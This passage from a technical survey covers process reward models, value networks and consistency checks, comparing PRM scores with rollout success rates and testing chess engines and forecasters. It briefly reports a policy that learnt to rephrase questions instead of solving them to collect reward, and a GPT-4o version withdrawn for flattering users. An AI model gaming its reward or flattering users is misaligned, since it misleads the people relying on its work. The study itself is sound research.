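Human labels were much better for finding errors, even though they made up the smallest dataset. The Qwen team's rollout labels were slightly better for choosing answers, but taking the most common of the eight answers did better than either, at 66.2%. The researchers attribute the rollout labels' weak error detection to rollouts that recover from a wrong step or go wrong after a correct one. They regard the best-of-8 result as misleading because correct answers get credit even when the reasoning is flawed. But the reversal would also be expected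 if models learn different things from the two kinds of label and choosing answers requires a forecast.

A PRM trained on hard labels learns neither to forecast success nor purely to judge correctness. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, at least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is 0.57 for p = 0.1 and 0.94 for p = 0.3. A PRM that learnt hard labels perfectly would score the prompt in the two-branch example 0.999, although only 60% of answers succeed. Its average score after the first step would be 0.977, so it would also fail a consistency check.

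Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend hard labels for PRMs that have to rely on rollouts. When they required more of the eight rollouts to succeed before calling a step correct, the PRMs did worse on both tests. For their released model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, they used hard labels and kept only solutions where the rollouts and a language model judge agreed on where the error was. This model reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench. Most of the calibration figures below come from it, so they describe how well a model that judges correctness can forecast outcomes.

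A soft label K/N, the fraction of N rollouts that succeed, estimates the chance of success, but with eight rollouts and a true probability of 0.5 its standard deviation is 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a PRM may learn this noise if training treats K/N as the true probability, and proposes treating the label as a count of successes instead. The usual cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so the noise does not bias it and averages out over many similar prefixes. But a large network may memorise each prefix's noisy label.

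The meaning of the score also determines how to combine scores across steps. If each score is the separate chance that its step is correct, multiplying them makes sense. If the scores are forecasts of whether the final answer will be correct, the last one already reflects the earlier steps. For example, forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 1 end in a prediction of certain success, but their product is 0.35. In the Qwen team's tests, the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product or minimum worked best for the others.

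### Whose continuations count

The continuation policy can differ from the language model that wrote the prefix. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) train a base policy by rewarding each step for its progress. They measure progress as the step's advantage under a second policy, called the prover, which is how much the step changes the prover's chance of success.

They prefer to score a step by its progress, meaning how much it changes the chance of success, because a bad step after a good prefix can still leave that chance high. In their example, a search has two prefixes with values of 0.60 and 0.30 and can keep two extensions. The best step from the weaker prefix raises its value to 0.50. One step from the stronger prefix raises its value to 0.70, and another lowers it to 0.55. A search that compares values keeps both extensions of the stronger prefix and drops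 the step that made the most progress.

If the prover is the base policy, progress adds nothing to reinforcement learning. Progress is then the policy's chance of success after the step minus the value of the prefix. That value is the same for every possible next step, so subtracting it does not change the direction of the average update. A very strong prover is no better, because it can succeed from almost anywhere and so gives nearly every step a progress of zero. In an experiment that used a strong prover's chance of success as the reward, the base policy learnt to rephrase the question and never solved it. A very weak prover also gives steps a progress of zero, because it fails from everywhere. Useful provers lie in between and may be weaker than the base policy, as long as they succeed more often after good steps than after bad ones.

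With Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, search guided by progress was over 8% more accurate than ranking finished answers with an outcome reward model. Reinforcement learning that rewarded progress needed about a sixth as many samples as reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model.

A prover's true success rates satisfy the martingale identity if the prover writes the next step, but usually not if the base policy writes it. In the two-branch example, suppose the prover chooses A nine times in ten. A consistency check that samples from the base policy then gives a violation of −0.15, which correctly measures how much worse the base policy's first step is than the prover's.

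### PRM scores against success rates

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, made the most detailed comparison of PRM scores with rollouts. They had six language models write eight answers to each question, then sampled eight continuations from every prefix of every answer at a temperature of 0.7. They treated the share of correct continuations as the true chance of success. The questions were the 500 competition problems in MATH500 and the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder competition.

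They report two main measures of error. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the PRM's score and the success rate. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the absolute difference between the average score and the average success rate within each band of similarly scored prefixes, averaged over the bands and weighted by the number of prefixes in each. The table gives both measures for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after recalibration. The two R1 models are small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

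| Language model | MATH500 Brier | MATH500 ECE | AIME Brier | AIME ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 → 0.069 | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.194 → 0.003 | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 → 0.121 | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.227 → 0.041 | 0.284 → 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.154 → 0.127 | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.330 → 0.073 | 0.401 → 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 → 0.082 | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.289 → 0.072 | 0.355 → 0.098 |
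| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 → 0.089 | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.385 → 0.078 | 0.476 → 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 → 0.083 | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.414 → 0.069 | 0.508 → 0.069 |

The original scores were mostly too high. Overestimates account for 71% to 92% of the Brier score on MATH500, depending on the language model, and for 97% to 99% on AIME. Park and colleagues say the problem is worse for weaker language models and harder questions. Their MATH500 figures broadly fit this, but the two R1 models have the largest errors on AIME, even though they do far better on it than the Llama models. This may be because their wrong solutions look more convincing.

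Sampling noise explains little of the original error. With eight continuations, it adds at most 0.031 to a Brier score, and less when the success rate is close to 0 or 1.

The effect of the errors is clearest when a program uses the score to decide how many answers to sample. If each answer succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p), rounded up.

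For C = 0.99, this is 7 answers if p = 0.5 and 44 if p = 0.1. Park and colleagues applied the rule with a limit of 64 answers. With the original PRM, the program sampled an average of 1.04 answers per MATH500 question, and Llama-3.2-1B got 22.8% right, compared with 47.6% when the PRM chose among all 64. With the recalibrated PRM, the program sampled 64% of the maximum, and the model got 46.2% right.

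These budgets imply that the PRM gave almost every bare MATH500 question a score of at least 0.99, because the rule allots a single answer only at that score or above, and the program applied it before any answer existed. On AIME, the average budget was still only 1.25 answers, although the six language models solve between 0.4% and 14% of the problems at the first attempt. The scores are far too high as forecasts, but they are reasonable as judgements of correctness so far, since an empty solution contains no errors.

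### Recalibration with quantiles

Park and colleagues fine-tuned the PRM on rollouts from 500 other MATH problems to correct its scores. They replaced its single output with estimates of the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. For a quantile β, the training loss is β times the error if the estimate is too low and 1 − β times the error if it is too high. At β = 0.1, the loss for an overestimate is nine times the loss for an equal underestimate, which pushes the output down to a level that the true success rate exceeds about 90% of the time.

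The "after" figures in the table use the 50% quantile. They improve in every row, by far the most on AIME, which was not used in training. The near-perfect result for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is less impressive because that model almost never succeeds there, so a constant score of zero would probably do about as well.

Simpler repairs such as isotonic regression worked less well, especially on AIME. They map each old score to a single new score, so an easy prefix and a hard prefix that both score 0.9 get the same correction. The recalibration curve of van der Laan and Kallus has the same limitation. Fine-tuning lets the PRM use the question's content and the step's position.

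Recalibration of this kind does not necessarily make a PRM consistent, because the martingale identity applies to means, not quantiles. Suppose a PRM cannot distinguish between two kinds of prefix, one that always fails and one that always succeeds, and 60% of prefixes are the failing kind. The mean success rate is 0.4, but the median is 0. If the next step reveals the kind, the median becomes 0 for 60% of prefixes and 1 for the other 40%, which averages to 0.4. A PRM that predicted the median perfectly would therefore fail a consistency check by 0.4. To check a recalibrated PRM, a tester needs an estimate of the mean, which is also the target of Nikulkov's training method.

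Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, estimate the whole distribution of success rates and can derive a mean from it. They use optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible. In one dimension, this means matching quantiles in order. They train a network to do this for each prefix, using the PRM's internal state as input. This prevents a higher quantile from getting a lower value than a lower one, which can happen when a model learns each quantile separately.

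With the same PRM and six language models, transport reduced the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for the paper's version of quantile regression. On AIME, transport reduced ECE by 52% and quantile regression reduced it by 25%.

The comparison favours transport in two ways. The researchers scored transport by its mean and quantile regression by its median, although the mean minimises a Brier score. For quantile regression, they also trained only a linear layer on top of the PRM, while Park and colleagues adjusted parts of the network itself. The MATH500 figures include questions used in training, so the AIME figures are better evidence.

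Even on AIME, recalibration left large errors. For R1-Qwen-7B, transport lowered the ECE from 0.770 to 0.423, whereas Park and colleagues had reported a fall from 0.508 to 0.069 for the same pair of models. Both papers describe the same calibration dataset, so the starting values should have been similar, but neither paper explains the difference. The size of the error is not well established, although its direction is.

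Transport can also make predictions worse. With ReasonEval-7B as the PRM and Qwen-2.5-7B as the language model, it raised the Brier score on MATH500 from 0.143 to 0.216. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how well the original PRM ranks prefixes.

### Errors of the PRM and changes of policy

A PRM can learn its training labels perfectly and still overestimate the success of a weaker language model. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two causes. Let q₁ be the chance of success under the policy that produced the training rollouts, and q₂ the chance under the policy that will use the PRM. Then

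score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The researchers call the first part of the error PRM uncertainty and the second part policy uncertainty. For example, suppose a strong policy would succeed 90% of the time, a weak one would succeed 40% of the time, and the PRM outputs 0.85. The total error for the weak policy is 0.45, which is the sum of −0.05 from the PRM and 0.50 from the change of policy.

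The researchers trained a process reward model (PRM) on mathematics questions with images. Its errors were centred on zero for new questions from a source used in training, with labels from the original rollouts, but were much larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. The researchers then estimated the success rate of a weaker language model, with two billion parameters, from 16 continuations per prefix. The PRM's scores were too high on average for this model, and the overestimate was larger on MathVision, a benchmark absent from the training data, than on a familiar dataset.

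The result on the familiar dataset is good evidence that a change of policy causes overestimation. The result on MathVision is harder to interpret because both the questions and the policy were new. The researchers would have needed rollouts from both policies at the same prefixes to separate the effects of the two changes.

A branching test could help tell the two causes apart without an answer key. The tester samples next steps from the policy used to produce the training labels, then from the policy now in use. If the PRM passes with the first and fails with the second, a change of policy is the likely cause. Passing with both would not rule out a policy change, because the policies may differ only in later steps.

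Qiao and colleagues reduce overestimation by training several output layers on one network and giving more weight to the lower scores. They multiply each output's weight by e^(−score/β), so a smaller β shifts more weight to the lower scores. With two equally trusted outputs of 0.8 and 0.4 and β = 0.4, the combined score is 0.51, compared with a plain average of 0.60. A second network adjusts the weights according to how reliable each output is for similar prefixes. The average ECE across four benchmarks was 0.186, compared with 0.257 for a standard PRM. A PRM trained with the count-based method of *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* had an ECE of 0.286, so modelling the noise in the labels did not improve calibration here.

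This caution may introduce a temporal violation, because it lowers the score only when the outputs disagree. If they disagree about early prefixes and agree about nearly finished answers, the reduction disappears as the answer nears completion and scores drift upwards. The 10% quantile of Park and colleagues could drift for the same reason. A deliberately low score may still be the better choice for deciding how many answers to sample.

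### PPO's value networks

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) ran a similar audit on the value networks in PPO. These networks are meant to predict success under the current policy, so large errors can't be explained by the score having a different purpose or by an outdated policy. The paper estimated the true value at each reasoning step from 256 rollouts, with a standard error of at most 0.031. Its main results are for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH dataset.

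The share of the network's predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65% during training. Some errors were extreme, with high scores for hopeless prefixes and low scores for good ones. Estimates from nine rollouts were within 0.05 in 70% to 90% of cases. If the true value is 0.5, an estimate from nine rollouts cannot be within 0.05, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most prefixes must therefore have had values near 0 or 1, which are easier to predict, yet the network was still off by more than 0.05 on at least a third of prefixes.

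In another test, the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the network gave its highest score to the step with the highest true value. For most of training, the network did little better than chance, even though its explained variance, the standard measure of a value network's quality, was between 0.7 and 0.9. Differences between easy and hard problems can inflate this measure, as they inflate correlations between partial and final scores.

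*VinePPO* replaces PPO's value network with nine rollouts from each step and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. For the 7B model, each training iteration took 583 seconds instead of 312, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer iterations and about two thirds of the time. With a smaller model, it needed a ninth of the iterations and a third of the time. The PPO runs used λ = 1, a setting in which errors in the value network only make training noisier, yet those errors still slowed training considerably.

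### What the audits say about temporal checks

The studies of PRMs and PPO value networks described here measured how far the scores were from success rates, but none also measured temporal violations in the same model. They therefore do not show whether a temporal check would have identified the badly calibrated models. Fujimoto and colleagues did compare Bellman errors with value errors, but for simulated robots.

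Any value error implies consistency violations, because Bellman errors must account for it. If Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores a bare AIME question 0.99 and a language model solves 10% of such questions, the Bellman errors from there to the outcome must total −0.89 on average. A test without an answer key can detect only the part of this fall that comes before the outcome. Some of it probably does, because the PRM located the first error in 55% of the flawed solutions to olympiad-level problems in ProcessBench. A drift test would then find a large violation, but the result would not show whether the PRM was forecasting poorly or judging correctness well.

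The errors of PPO's value network grew as the reasoning progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest this is because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied. The growth is compatible with scores that are perfectly consistent until the last step. The errors of such scores would form a martingale, because both the scores and the true values do. The average size of a martingale's values can grow or stay the same but cannot shrink, so shrinking errors would have proved a temporal violation.

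Researchers could fill this gap with little extra work, because Park and colleagues have published their questions, prefixes and estimated success rates. A tester could use the PRM to score consecutive prefixes from the same answers, compute the drift at each step and compare it with the calibration error, all without generating new text. The five-step test in *VinePPO* came even closer to this check. Subtracting the network's score for the prefix from the average of its five scores would have given an estimate of the Bellman error.

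There is also evidence that a useful forecast can be inconsistent by design. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) estimates the chance of eventual success by assuming that a solution is in either a reliable or an unreliable state and may switch between them. If the tracker gives the reliable state a probability of 0.9 and each state has a 5% chance of switching, that probability falls to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 before the tracker processes any new text. This is inconsistent because a forecast of a fixed outcome should not change without new evidence. Still, on the hardest MATH500 problems the method lowered the Brier score by 0.156 compared with a moving average of the original scores.

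Better probability estimates did not always produce better rankings. On AIME problems, the same method lowered the Brier score by 0.182, but its AUROC, the chance that a successful answer scores higher than a failed one, was 0.107 below that of the best simple alternative. A search program that only ranks prefixes might perform worse with the better-calibrated score.

### The cost of rollouts and of branching

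A tester can measure average calibration without repeated rollouts, because every ordinary answer is already one continuation of each of its prefixes. The tester groups prefixes by score and counts how many of the answers in each group were correct. Repeated rollouts are useful for finding the error at a particular prefix, but they take a lot of compute. If answers have ten steps on average, Park and colleagues' procedure requires 500 × 8 × 10 × 8 = 320,000 continuations to recalibrate a PRM for one language model.

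One-step branching generates much less text than full rollouts. For a ten-step answer, eight rollouts from the question and from each of the nine unfinished prefixes require 8 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 440 generated steps, while eight one-step branches from the same points require 80. For a 100-step answer, the totals are 40,400 and 800. The PRM also has to score every branch, but reading a step usually takes less time than generating it.

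A single branch is also less noisy than a rollout, which includes the randomness of all later steps. In the two-branch example, the variance is 0.06 for the next score and 0.24 for the final reward, so branching takes a quarter as many samples to reach the same standard error.

However, the two methods measure different errors. Suppose a question has a true value of 0.5, its score is 0.1 too high, and the solution has ten steps that each contribute equally to the variance of 0.25. To detect the value error at two standard errors, a tester needs 100 rollouts, or 1,000 steps of text. How much branching costs depends on where the Bellman errors occur:

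- If the whole error arises at the first step, ten branches from the question are enough, so branching is a hundred times cheaper.
- If each step contributes 0.01, the tester needs 1,000 branches from the question to detect its share, which is as much text as the rollouts.
- If the whole error arises when the outcome arrives, no amount of branching between unfinished prefixes will find it. Comparing the last scores of ordinary answers with their outcomes will, and it needs an answer key but no extra text.

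## Tests on chess engines, forecasters and reasoning models

Chess engines play so much better than people that nobody can reliably judge whether their evaluation of a single position is correct. Forecasts of distant events and judgements about contested opinions are also hard to check. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) therefore tested whether related outputs were consistent with each other. If an engine gives different scores to two positions that must have the same value, at least one score is wrong, although the test does not show which.

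### Chess evaluations before and after a move

Two of the chess tests compare a position with the one that follows it. In the forced-move test, the player has only one legal move, so playing it cannot change the result. In the recommended-move test, the engine plays the move it rates highest. An engine's evaluation assumes best play by both sides, so it should stay the same after the best move. This rule uses the value of the best next position, rather than the average over all next positions as in the martingale identity. FaRMA, the search method that scores a prefix by its best completion, uses the same rule. Because the next position is fixed, a single large change in the evaluation is evidence of an error, whereas a test of a value model needs many samples.

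Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, on 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In the main tests, it searched 400 nodes (positions that could arise later in the game) for each evaluation. The table shows how often the score changed by more than a given amount.

| Test | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
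|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

In one position from a master game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended moving a rook. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

More search made such failures rarer. With a single node, 11.2% of recommended moves changed the score by more than 0.25, compared with 0.2% with 400 nodes and 0.03% with 3,200. Search may also explain why recommended moves cause more failures than forced ones. A forced move is the only legal one, so the engine already devotes its whole search to the position after it. If there are several legal moves, part of the search goes to the alternatives, so playing the recommended move lets the engine look further along one line. Picking the highest-rated move also favours moves that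 the engine has overrated, and their scores tend to fall back later.

Every chess position is a win, draw or loss under perfect play. A score of 0.4 can only reflect uncertainty about what a longer calculation would find, so some change is unavoidable as the engine calculates further. Fluri and colleagues accept small changes for a similar reason. The martingale condition would also allow large changes, as long as they averaged zero across positions with the same score. The published rates measure absolute changes, so they show that individual evaluations were wrong, but not whether Leela's scores drift in a predictable direction.

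Stronger engines were not always more consistent. The researchers matched two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman engine, to Leela's strength. Recommended moves changed the score by more than 0.25 in 5.1% of cases for the version that evaluates positions with a neural network, and in 1.6% for the version with handwritten evaluation rules. However, the handwritten version needed about fifty times as many nodes to play equally well. With the same number of nodes as the neural version, it was much weaker. It still failed slightly less often on recommended moves (4.4% against 5.1%), but twice as often on forced moves (5.6% against 2.8%).

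Deliberately looking for failures finds them more often than testing random positions does. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights should not change its value. When Leela searched 1,600 nodes, its scores for 0.05% of random boards differed by more than 0.5 between orientations. A genetic algorithm that looked for such boards raised the share to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

### Forecasts that should add up

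Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to language models that predict world events. One of them is the martingale identity for a single piece of news Q:

P(event) = P(event if Q) × P(Q) + P(event if not Q) × P(not Q).

In the two-branch example, Q would be "the first step is A". The tester asks the model for each probability in a separate query, so the check doesn't need outcomes or sampled continuations. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed it in 45% to 47% of cases. The check tolerated errors up to about the size of giving two rival candidates chances of 50% and 60%, which add up to 110%.

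The researchers then asked whether forecasters with smaller violations were more accurate. They compared eight language models, most of them with several prompting methods, and measured accuracy by the Brier score. They measured violations by the profit a bettor could guarantee and by a statistical distance. For the martingale identity, the correlations with the Brier score were 0.20 and 0.77 on questions from forecasting sites, and −0.11 and 0.06 on questions generated from news articles. For another check, that P(A) × P(B if A) should equal P(A and B), the correlations were between 0.69 and 0.92.

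The check closest to temporal consistency was therefore an unreliable guide to accuracy. Even the high correlations between consistency and accuracy may partly reflect general ability, since better models tend to do well on both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, they became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate.

### Reasoning that strengthens the first opinion

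He and colleagues used the regression of change on present belief to study how language models reason. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4, in three domains:

- Forecasting questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket, a prediction market.
- Questions of opinion came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite counterarguments.
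- In paper review, the model decided whether ICLR, a machine learning conference, should accept a submission, given its abstract and reviews.

Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. The researchers ran each with no system prompt, with a "critical thinking" prompt that told it to consider that it might be wrong, and with a "prior-conforming" prompt that told it to argue only for its existing belief.

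GPT-4o acted as a judge for the reasoning models. Given the question and the list of reasoning steps, it filled in a probability before the first step and after each one. The reasoning models did not report their own probabilities because He and colleagues considered such reports poorly calibrated.

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive, and 48 of those were significant at the 5% level. The table shows the published slopes averaged over the six models.

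| Domain | No system prompt | Critical thinking | Prior-conforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

The slopes are per step. In forecasting, the prompts had the intended effect, and the slope was more than three times as large with the prior-conforming prompt as with the critical thinking prompt. In paper review, however, the prior-conforming prompt produced the only three negative slopes. He et al. report an average of 0.086 for this domain, which matches the average of the slopes' absolute values. The signed average is 0.057.

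Debate changed the pattern. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero. In paper review, all 18 slopes were positive, and the largest was 0.25.

The researchers also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 because it flattered users. Its slope on r/ChangeMyView questions was 0.070, compared with 0.067 for the version they tested a week later, although the prompts differed somewhat. So the regression barely detected a well-known fault. This is not very surprising, because the regression measures how a model handles its own first opinion when it reasons, and flattery has to do with the user's opinion.

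The judging procedure may have caused some of the positive slopes. In the published prompt, the judge receives all the reasoning steps at once, with instructions to score each one using only that step and the earlier ones. If later steps still influence earlier scores, even perfect forecasts will show a positive slope. Suppose the correct beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and their changes from step to step have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the judge moves every score one fifth of the way towards the next step's correct belief, the slope is about 0.04, slightly more than the average in forecasting. Showing the judge one additional step at a time would prevent this.

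The judge is also prompted for its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". The slopes therefore describe how the reasoning affects GPT-4o's assessment, and may not reflect the reasoning model's own confidence.

Random noise in the judge's scores instead pushes slopes down. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this regression and Augenblick and Rabin's movement test to language model agents, and corrects both for noise in the estimated beliefs.

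### Whether the slope tracks accuracy

To find out whether entrenchment matters, He and colleagues compared the absolute value of the slope with the Brier score. Each data point was one combination of model, prompt, reasoning method and domain, tested on more than 100 questions. The published slopes cover 18 such combinations for step-by-step forecasting.

Larger slopes were associated with worse forecasts. A forecaster that always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. On the fitted line for step-by-step forecasting, a slope of zero corresponded to a score just below 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 to a score above it. The association held when the researchers controlled for possible confounders such as the model or the prompt.

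The evidence comes mainly from forecasting. Questions on r/ChangeMyView have no known answers. He et al. acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a correlation in paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard.

A simple calculation suggests that slopes of this size do little direct harm. Suppose the correct forecast is 0.7, the average forecast is 0.5, and ten steps of reasoning add no information. A slope of 0.04 at each step multiplies the distance from the average by 1.04¹⁰ = 1.48 and moves the forecast to about 0.80. This raises the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.219. If the Brier scores of two combinations differ by much more than 0.009, entrenchment is probably not the main reason.

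He and colleagues describe the link as causal in one passage, but their comparison does not establish causation. The 18 combinations share the same six models, so they are not independent. The prior-conforming prompt also tells the model not to mention opposing arguments, which could harm its forecasts in other ways. The comparison uses absolute slopes, so it does not distinguish overreaction from entrenchment.

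A positive slope can appear even when reasoning improves the forecasts. In the same study, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. If events that first receive a probability of 0.6 happen 70% of the time, reasoning that raises the forecast to 0.7 improves it but also contributes to a positive slope. Where outcomes are known, a tester can check whether reasoning helped by measuring calibration before and after it.

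### Imagined data and repeated answers

The regression in these experiments followed earlier work in which language models extended lists of data. Besides their coin experiment, Falck and colleagues gave models 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, or records of 80 fictional patients, and sampled continuations half as long as the data. In the number test they report in most detail, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. With patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

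Falck and colleagues' motivating example is a drug trial with results from 50 of its 100 patients. Suppose the company asks a language model to generate results for the other 50 and then predict how well the drug works. The generated results add no information about the drug, so averaged over many runs, they should not change the prediction. If they do, the prediction depends on how many patients' results the model generated first. The researchers call this an "introspective hallucination".

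*From Drift to Coherence* uses a test closer to ordinary use. The researchers prompt a language model to answer the same multiple-choice question 100 times in a row, with one letter per line. They can read the probability of each option directly from the model at every line, so they don't need a judge. When Llama 3.1 8B answered a commonsense question, its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A stable average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient.

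Two methods reduced the early drift. In the first, called seeding, the researchers asked the question in the ordinary way several times and put those answers at the start of the list. In the second, they fine-tuned the model so that its probabilities for early answers matched its average probabilities a few answers later, which served as fixed targets. Combining the two methods reduced drift the most.

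The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA and TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge.

| Method | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | TinyMMLU accuracy | TinyMMLU ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78.0% | 0.107 | 61.2% | 0.246 |
| Repeated answers | 50.0% | 0.127 | 46.0% | 0.176 |
| Repeated answers, one seed | 74.0% | 0.152 | 59.2% | 0.154 |
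| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 61.2% | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 | 62.2% | 0.157 |

Drift decreased with more seeds, but calibration error fell on TinyMMLU and rose on CommonsenseQA. Fine-tuning also had mixed effects. With only 100 or 200 questions per set, some of these differences may be noise. The paper concludes that reducing martingale violations does not steadily improve calibration.

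Asking for a list instead of a single answer lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 78% to 50%, so the change of prompt altered the beliefs that the researchers wanted to measure. The list prompt also tells the model that each answer must be independent of the previous ones. A model that followed this instruction exactly would give the same probabilities on every line and show no drift, so the test partly measures instruction-following.

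### From reasoning models to value models

A model that reasons about an election receives no new evidence about it, so one could object that rules for updating on evidence do not apply to its reasoning. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) studies the more familiar case of models that receive information published after their training, and compares their revisions with those of human forecasters. A large revision may be correct in this case, because the martingale property constrains only the average revision over all the news that might have arrived. A tester cannot rerun events to sample that other news.

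The objection is right that reasoning differs from evidence. A coherent forecaster may change its forecast after a calculation, as Leela does after a deeper search, but it still should not be able to predict the direction of the change. The slopes that He and colleagues found show a very simple pattern. If beliefs 0.2 above the average usually gain another 0.02, the forecaster can add the 0.02 at the start without further reasoning. Limited computing power therefore hardly justifies missing this pattern, though it may justify missing subtler ones.

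The objection is weaker for value models, because each new step is evidence about whether the answer will succeed. A tester can also return to the prefix and sample other next steps.

Measurement is also easier with a value model, which outputs a number directly, so the tester needs neither a judge nor a special prompt to elicit a belief. The same is true of reward models and PRMs that output a score from a trained layer. Language models prompted to grade answers in words are harder to measure because their scores depend on the wording of the instructions. If they grade several steps in one pass, later steps may also influence the scores of earlier ones.

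Slopes measured per reasoning step can't be applied directly to single tokens. A slope of 0.04 per reasoning step is possible over ten steps, but the same slope per token would multiply a belief's distance from the average by about 50 over 100 tokens. A belief only 0.02 above an average of 0.5 would then have to exceed 1. Slopes per token must therefore be much smaller on average, and a tester who compares a value model with a reasoning model should measure both over similar amounts of text.

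## Training models to be consistent

Comparing existing models cannot show whether consistency itself makes scores more accurate, because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Researchers can instead train one copy of a model to be consistent and compare it with an otherwise identical copy, but most of these experiments change two things at once. An ordinary reward model learns only from its score for the finished answer. A model trained for consistency gets a target for every prefix, and that target depends partly on the model's own later scores. A target for every prefix should improve consistency by itself, since a model that correctly predicts the outcome from every prefix is consistent. To find out whether using the later scores also helps, researchers need a comparison model trained on every prefix with only the final outcome as its target.

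### Learning from later predictions

Maystre and colleagues train classifiers that read a text token by token and predict its class after each one. The conventional method, which they call direct cross-entropy, uses the true class as the target at every token. Their TC-λ loss mixes the true class with the classifier's own later predictions. For a text of T tokens, the target after token t is

z_t = λ^(T−t) × true class + (1 − λ) × (p_{t+1} + λp_{t+2} + … + λ^(T−t−1) p_T),

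where p_t is the prediction after t tokens and λ lies between 0 and 1. The weights add up to one. At λ = 1, the target is always the true class, as in the conventional method. At λ = 0, it is the next prediction, except at the last token, where it is the true class.

Suppose an answer in the two-branch example begins with B and succeeds, and the model already gives B its correct score of 0.3. The prompt's target is 1 at λ = 1, 0.3 at λ = 0 and 0.65 at λ = 0.5. The λ = 1 target is right on average over many answers, but noisy because it includes the luck of the later steps. The λ = 0 target is less noisy, but it would be wrong if the model had misjudged B. Training treats the later predictions as fixed targets. Predicting the average target minimises the cross-entropy loss, so TC-λ pulls the model towards consistency on the probability scale.

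Learning from later predictions can greatly reduce the data needed when different sequences pass through the same states. Maystre and colleagues prove this benefit for a chain with several layers of W states each. A sequence moves from any state to a random state in the next layer, and from the last layer it ends in one of two classes with equal probability, so the correct predicted probability of either class is 0.5 in every state. The direct method estimates the prediction for a starting state from only the sequences that began there, about one in W. The consistent method uses the estimates for the states that came next, which are based on sequences from every starting state. With enough data, its expected squared error is W times smaller than the direct method's. With 10 states per layer and 200 sequences, the standard error is about 0.11 for the direct estimate and 0.035 for the consistent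 one.

This argument does not carry over directly to text. Once two answers diverge, they never reach the same prefix again, so the possible answers form a tree with only one path to each prefix. If a model stored a separate estimate for every prefix, the two methods would give the same result. Any saving must therefore come from the network treating similar prefixes alike, such as two derivations that reach the same equation in different words. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not strictly apply to large language models, but they expect the intuition to hold.

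### Verifying school mathematics

They tested the loss on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. For each of the 7,473 training problems, they sampled 32 solutions from the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B and kept one correct and one incorrect. They then trained two verifiers, one with TC-λ and one with direct cross-entropy, to predict after every token whether the solution would be correct. After only eight tokens, the TC-λ verifier distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of almost 0.7, clearly better than the cross-entropy verifier.

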